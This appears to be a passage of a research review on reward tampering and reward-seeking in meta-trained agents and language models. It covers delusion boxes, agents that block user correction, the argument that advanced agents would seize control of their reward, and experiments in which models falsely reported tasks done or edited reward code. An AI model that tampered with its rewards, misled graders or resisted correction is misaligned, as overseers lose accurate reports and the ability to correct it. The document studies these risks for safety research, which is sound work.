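GPT-5.5 did well without the instruction partly by calling several groups at once, so it often completed the task without settling on the right tools. The instruction helped the two models that scored highest on a general index of capability and did little for the other two. There were only 16 runs per model without the instruction and eight with it, but a sentence in the prompt may correct some agents better than an unannounced change in feedback.

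An operator who knows when the change happens can also delete the old record. The agent then has no outdated rewards to overcome, but it loses anything in the record that is still true, such as the layout of a building.

Changing the reward is a poor way to make an agent stop, because an agent whose reward suddenly drops to zero will probably try something else. To be stopped through its reward, an agent would need an action that amounts to stopping, and training in which that action was sometimes the best one.

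### Whoever controls the signal

An agent that responds quickly to its operator's corrections also responds quickly to anyone else who can write to the reward input. The statistician that expects swaps, for example, will leave the correct arm after two false zeros as readily as it leaves the wrong arm after two true zeros. Soares and colleagues define corrigibility in terms of an agent's programmers, but an agent that only follows its signal does not distinguish them from an intruder.

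Orseau and Armstrong say they do not want an agent that anyone can interrupt at any time, and they mention a digitally signed message as one way to trigger an interruption. A similar check could protect the reward input, provided the check is outside the agent and the agent can't influence it. If the agent had to decide whose corrections to accept, it would need a preference for its legitimate operators that no reward signal could override. That preference would be a standing goal, and the hopeful argument depends on the agent not having one.

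## Whether such an agent would tamper with its reward

A digital signature can stop an intruder from writing to the reward input, but the agent may still be able to change the number it reads. It could alter the program that calculates the reward or block the sensors that the program relies on. An agent that does this instead of performing its task is tampering with its reward. The classical arguments about tampering concern idealised agents that maximise reward by definition. A meta-trained network has whatever aims its training produced, so the arguments apply to it only in part.

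### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine an agent that can rewrite its own inputs. Every observation passes through a device called a delusion box before it reaches the agent:

oₜ = d(aₜ, eₜ)

where eₜ is what the environment sends, oₜ is what the agent observes, and d is a function that the agent programs as part of its action aₜ. At first the box changes nothing. The reward is part of the observation and lies between 0 and 1, so an agent that maximises reward will program the box to show a constant 1.

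The agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it would earn without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), which assumes the agent would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

p > 1/(2 − r̄)

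If the ordinary task pays 0.6 per step, this threshold is about 71%.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. The first has a goal, defined as a pattern in its observations, and uses the box to produce that pattern sooner. The second tries to predict its inputs and uses the box to make them predictable. The third seeks knowledge, and it is the only one of the four that avoids constant use of the box, because it can't learn about the environment from observations it wrote itself. The first agent shows that a standing goal doesn't prevent tampering if the goal concerns what the agent observes rather than what is true of the environment.

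In a second version, the environment can also overwrite the agent's program. Once the box shows a constant reward of 1, only a change to the agent's own code can lower its reward. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simple case, the best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Because it needs to overwrite only the reward, it still receives accurate information about the world and can use it to protect itself.

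An in-context agent receives the same kind of history as Ring and Orseau's agent, including rewards. Their agent maximises reward by definition, but nothing in an RL² network's design requires it to pursue the reward it receives as input.

### Agents that value outcomes

Dewey (2011) argues in *Learning What to Value* that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. The alternative is an agent that values outcomes. Such a cleaning robot would gain nothing by making its dirt sensor read zero, because it would predict that the floor would still be dirty.

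This remedy works only if the agent can tell the outcome apart from the reward reading. An agent that uses reward as evidence but takes every reward at face value can't do that. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that an agent that values outcomes needs an accurate model of its environment. But he replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger whatever their values are.

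*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, for example by editing the function's source code or influencing the feedback used to train it. It can also tamper with the information the function receives about the world. For example, a robot that covers a camera leaves the reward function intact but gives it false information. Neither kind includes exploiting a badly chosen reward function that is working as written.

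They illustrate the first kind with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent observes the reward

R = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

where θ_d and θ_r are each either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the function starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. There is also a square for each of the two numbers, and the agent can change a number's sign by standing on its square. The table shows the best behaviour for four designs of agent.

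| What the agent optimises | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| The reward it will observe | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything |
| Future states scored by the current reward function, allowing for how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Future states scored by the current reward function, ignoring how a change would affect its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user or change the numbers, and gathers diamonds |
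| The reward function the user intends, which it learns from the user | Visits the user at once and gathers diamonds |

The second agent doesn't alter its reward function, but it also prevents the user from correcting it, much like an agent that blocks a change of task. The third agent plans as if it will pursue the current function for the rest of the episode, so it has no reason to protect or change the function. The fourth seeks better information about the user's intentions, which Everitt and colleagues note could cause trouble, for instance if the agent interrogated the user by force.

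These results describe what each agent has reason to do, given its objective. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether training produces a network with that objective. The safer designs are also hard to apply to in-context agents. An RL² agent reads individual rewards instead of a reward function, so it has no function to apply to imagined future states. MetaBFM comes closer because it fits a reward function to the rewards received so far. But if the agent tampered by accident, it would fit the function to the false rewards as well, and might then conclude that the tampered state was valuable.

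### The argument that an agent would test what reward means

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from its observations can never distinguish the message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. The agent sees the display through a camera and tries to maximise the number. The argument then goes as follows:

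1. Past rewards have always matched the number on the box. They have also always matched the number the camera saw.
2. Unless the agent began with strong convictions about such details, it should consider both explanations plausible.
3. The explanations disagree about what would happen if the camera saw a different number from the one on the box. The agent can arrange this by putting a piece of paper with a number on it in front of the camera.
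4. If the test risks little reward, a rational agent will try it.
5. The reward will match the number on the paper. The agent then rules out the first explanation and concentrates on what the camera sees.
6. The agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from damage or interference, so a sufficiently powerful agent would compete with people for resources they need to survive.

The first two steps follow from Bayes' rule. If both explanations gave every past reward the same probability, then after any amount of ordinary experience h,

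P(camera | h) / P(box | h) = P(camera) / P(box)

A longer record doesn't help the agent choose between them. It could have a million untampered rewards and still be exactly as uncertain as it was at the start.

A simple example shows why even a small doubt could be enough for step 4. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step and has T steps left. The test takes two steps, during which the agent earns nothing. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can then earn 1 per step, and otherwise it goes back to earning 0.6. Let q be its probability for the camera explanation. The expected gain from testing is

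0.4q(T − 2) − 1.2

which is positive when q is above 3/(T − 2). With 20 steps left, q has to be above 17%. With 1,000 steps left, 0.3% is enough. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead would rarely find the test worthwhile, and short-sightedness of this kind is one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss. The others include imitating people and limiting how hard the agent optimises, and they describe concerns about all of them.

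### Where the argument can fail

Step 2 depends on what the agent already believes. A network trained only in simulated dark rooms has no experience of cameras, displays or computers, and might assign almost no probability to explanations involving them. This protection against tampering weakens as agents do more work in the physical world, or start from language models trained on text about computers and sensors. The Conversation explicitly states this assumption and presents it as plausible rather than certain.

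A more basic objection concerns step 5. The agent already knows that it will read whatever number is in front of the camera, so the test can change its goal only if it was trying to find out what produces that number. If it was instead trying to find out how good the world is, and using the number as a clue, it would learn from the test only that paper can fool a camera. An agent that uses evidence sensibly would not treat a number it wrote itself as information about the task.

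Turner's argument that reward need not become an agent's aim supports this objection, but an in-context agent has to investigate its rewards to do well. If it plays an unfamiliar game 50 times, it must find out what raises the score and then do more of it. A defender of Cohen and colleagues could say the agent is already optimising reward on purpose. That description is fair as long as the score and success in the game coincide, but it doesn't settle what the agent would do if it could edit the score.

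Turner also suggests, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that an intelligent agent might avoid a reward button because pressing it would train the agent to care about something else. A robot that wants to put away trash would foresee that, after enough presses, it would stop doing so. An agent with frozen weights lacks this reason, because reward can't change its weights. It would still have a reason to avoid tampering if it needed accurate rewards in its context to do its task.

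Meta-training can also resolve the ambiguity in step 1. The argument assumes that the message and the intended state of the world have always coincided for the agent. An outer loop can include tasks in which the displayed reward is false and score the agent on the true reward, so that the weights come to favour one explanation over the other. But some process must also produce that score, so the same ambiguity applies to it. A network might learn to seek the intended outcome or whatever the outer loop will score highly.

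### A 20-step task with a way to tamper

Suppose a trial lasts 20 steps and doing the task earns a reward of 0.6 per step, or 12 in all. The agent can instead use the first three steps to rewire the display, earning nothing during that time. The display then shows a reward of 1 on each of the remaining 17 steps, or 17 in all, but the true reward is 0 because the task goes undone. Whether training encourages the rewiring depends on whether the outer loop credits the displayed reward or the true one.

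| Training | Credit for the task | Credit for tampering | Effect on tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the displayed reward | 12 | 17 | Reinforced, by a margin of 5 |
| Credits the true reward | 12 | 0 | Discouraged, by a margin of 12 |
| Offers no way to tamper | 12 | – | Neither |

In the first case, the outer loop favours tampering whatever the agent's aims are and whether or not the network understands the display, because any habit that leads to the rewiring gets more credit than doing the task. With n steps left, tampering yields a displayed reward of n − 3 and the task yields 0.6n, so tampering yields more only if at least eight steps remain.

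A designer who can't measure the true reward on every trial could check some of them. If inspectors caught a fraction c of the tampering trials and credited those with the true reward of 0, tampering would earn 17(1 − c) on average, which is less than 12 when c is above 5/17, or about 29%. The inspections would have to catch tampering that the agent hid, or training would favour hiding it.

In the second case, the agent learns that a rewired display is worthless, but perhaps only for the kinds of rewiring it has encountered. The transformer trained against fixed reward-poisoning attackers had almost no protection against adaptive ones. Similarly, an agent trained not to tamper with one display might fail to recognise another form of tampering.

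In the third case, training selects neither for tampering nor against it, and the agent's behaviour depends on how it generalises. Suppose its training rewards were always accurate, so that it learned to try unfamiliar actions and repeat whatever led to higher numbers. If it then happened to rewire the display, it would see a reward of 1 where the task had given 0.6, and its record would look just like that of an agent that had found a better way to do the task. Both an evidence user with no experience of false rewards and a signal maximiser would keep tampering. They might differ before the first tampering, because a signal maximiser that understood the display would have a reason to look for a way to rewire it.

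However, such an agent may not pursue every high number. A display rewired to show 1,000 might confuse it, as an unfamiliar reward of 3 seems to have confused a transformer in the reward-poisoning experiments.

Unlike RL², the other two methods train the transformer to imitate, so whether it learns to tamper depends on what it imitates. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer imitates an oracle, which would never choose rewiring if it used the true reward. In Algorithm Distillation, if the source algorithm learned from the displayed reward and discovered the rewiring, the transformer would learn to discover it too.

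The in-context control agents in the experiments described earlier could not alter their own rewards, so those experiments don't test for tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention REALab, a framework for studying tampering experimentally, and the code for their rocks-and-diamonds grid is public. A researcher could turn the grid into a meta-training test by rearranging its objects and squares for each task. The outer loop would train one group of agents on the displayed reward and a second on the intended reward. A third group would train with the two number squares blocked off.

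The third group would be the most informative. At test, the researcher would open the squares, and stepping on them would raise the displayed reward in half the tasks and have no effect in the rest. If agents stepped on the squares equally often in both halves, they might only be exploring something new. If they returned more often in the tasks where the squares raised the displayed reward, that reward would be the reason. The researcher could then help separate evidence users from signal maximisers by showing agents in advance, in a form they had learned to read, that the squares change only the display.

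### Language models that saw their scores

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave language models more opportunity to cheat. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on five tasks that an earlier team had designed to allow specification gaming, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. They also tested two other OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on the fourth task. After each attempt, the model saw its reward. If the reward was too low, the researchers prompted it to reflect on how to improve, and it tried again with the earlier attempts and reflections still in its context. McKee-Reid and colleagues call this in-context reinforcement learning.

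In the fourth task, the model could succeed only by editing a checklist file to make a user think it had completed research tasks that it had not. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts without reflection, but did in 2% of its runs with reflection. GPT-4o did it in 0.2% of separate attempts. With reflection, the rate for the other models rose to as much as 97%, and the more capable models generally needed fewer rounds.

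Extra attempts alone don't explain the result for GPT-4o mini. Even if each run had contained ten attempts, a 2% success rate per run would correspond to about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, but there were none. Something in the context made the strategy more likely. The runs with reflection added scores, earlier failures, and an instruction to reflect and improve, and any of these could have been responsible.

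The models' motives are also unclear. In one run on an easier checklist task, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini first reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete. After one reflection, it planned to deceive the user and then falsely reported that everything was done. In some other runs, the model instead tried to help by finishing the remaining items, although the prompt said it was too late for that. The designers also built the tasks so that only gaming could earn a high reward, so the experiment can't measure how often the models would cheat if honest work could also succeed.

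Editing the checklist resembles tampering with a reward function's inputs because it gives false information to whoever judges the work. The fifth task tested whether the model would edit the code that calculates its reward, which is the other kind of tampering. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini edited that code through reflection alone.

McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own successful attempts at the earlier tasks, one task after another. When they collected those attempts through reflection, the resulting model edited its reward function in rare cases in two of three training runs. When they used single attempts instead, it never did, but two of those three runs stopped early because the model produced too few successes to continue. The model that tampered was making a single attempt with no earlier scores in its context, so the tendency to tamper was by then in its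 weights, though feedback in the context had helped find the training examples.

### Models that reason about their graders

Later work has paid more attention to models that seek high scores without being shown any. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a reward-seeker as a model that targets the judgments of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of the behaviour its designers intended. The paper cites studies in which versions of several leading models saved during training reasoned explicitly, without special prompting, about what the grader would score highly.

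A model can reason about its grader without being a reward-seeker, just as a person taking an exam can think about how it will be marked and still care about the subject. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies models whose reinforcement learning rewarded misbehaviour, includes a test that captures part of this distinction. In the test, a user begins a request by claiming to be one of the model's graders. A second language model then reads the first one's private reasoning and judges separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader or the scoring as a reason to comply, and whether it expresses suspicion of a test or a false claim.

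A model that mentions the supposed grader only to dismiss the claim would count under the first and third questions but not the second, which is the closest to reward-seeking. But the judging model reads only the reasoning, not the final answer, and a reason that a model writes down may not have caused its behaviour. A stronger test would also check whether the model complies less often when the same request comes from someone with no power over its score.

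### Would training favour reward-seeking?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the fact that very different motivations can lead to the same successful behaviour in training. A model might pursue reward for its own sake, have a mixture of habits that reward has shaped, or have some unrelated long-term goal. A model with any of these motivations would score highly, so a high score alone can't show which one it has.

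Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and the model can pursue it without reasoning at length about how high scores serve some further aim. The same two properties make related goals plausible. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) gives the example of a model that wants each action reinforced, rather than high reward for the whole episode.

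Models with these goals similar to reward-seeking could respond differently from one another to a chance to tamper. In the 20-step example, the first three steps earn nothing. A model that seeks a high total reward would accept that loss, while one that seeks a high reward at every step might not.

Reinforcement learning on diverse environments may favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which such training can favour patterns of thought that are useful in every environment, if what the model learns in one environment carries over to others. Suppose there are 100 equally common tasks. A habit that helps with only one of them gets reinforced in 1% of episodes, while a general habit of working out what will be rewarded could get reinforced in every episode.

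Meta-training uses this kind of variety, so by this argument it should favour general habits. Maximising the reward signal is one such habit, but working out what the task calls for and doing it is just as general. Training reinforces both equally unless the credited reward sometimes favours something other than the intended task, as it does when a grader has exploitable mistakes.

Some replies to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* question how to choose between motivations that score equally well. One commenter argues that the larger number of possible hidden long-term goals doesn't by itself make models with such goals more likely, because it also matters how likely neural networks are to learn each goal. Another points out that slow reasoning counts against a motivation only if it lowers the reward, in which case the selection already accounts for it. *Clarifying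 the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the original account left out how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them.

### Reward in the context and reward inferred from training

A bandit agent and a language model that reasons about its grader can both seem to pursue reward, but they may have different targets. The bandit agent receives a number after every pull and, if it is a signal maximiser, tries to raise that number. The language model often sees no score while it works. If it seeks reward, it aims for a good judgment from a grader it has inferred from its training, and it could keep doing so after training ends, when there may be no grader.

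| | Reward read in the context | Reward inferred from training |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent would pursue | The displayed number | The grader's expected judgment |
| How it might tamper | Change the display or the number in its record | Mislead the grader or alter the grading code |
| Effect of hiding the displayed reward | Takes away the number it pursues | Need not change its aim |
| What an experimenter should vary | The displayed scores | What the model believes about its grader |

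A language model can also use scores to infer what its grader wants. It would then treat the displayed score as evidence while seeking the reward it is actually credited with. If it knew that the displayed score was false, it would ignore that score and keep working for the credited reward. Such a model would pass a test in which it could rewrite the displayed score, but it might still tamper with the grading code if it had access.

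An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by telling a model that the scores in its record were random and offering it three answers. The first would do what the user asked, the second would resemble the highest-scoring answers in the record, and the third would fit a separate description of how the grader will mark the final answer. An agent that pursued the displayed number might still choose the second answer, while one that pursued its grader's approval would choose the third.
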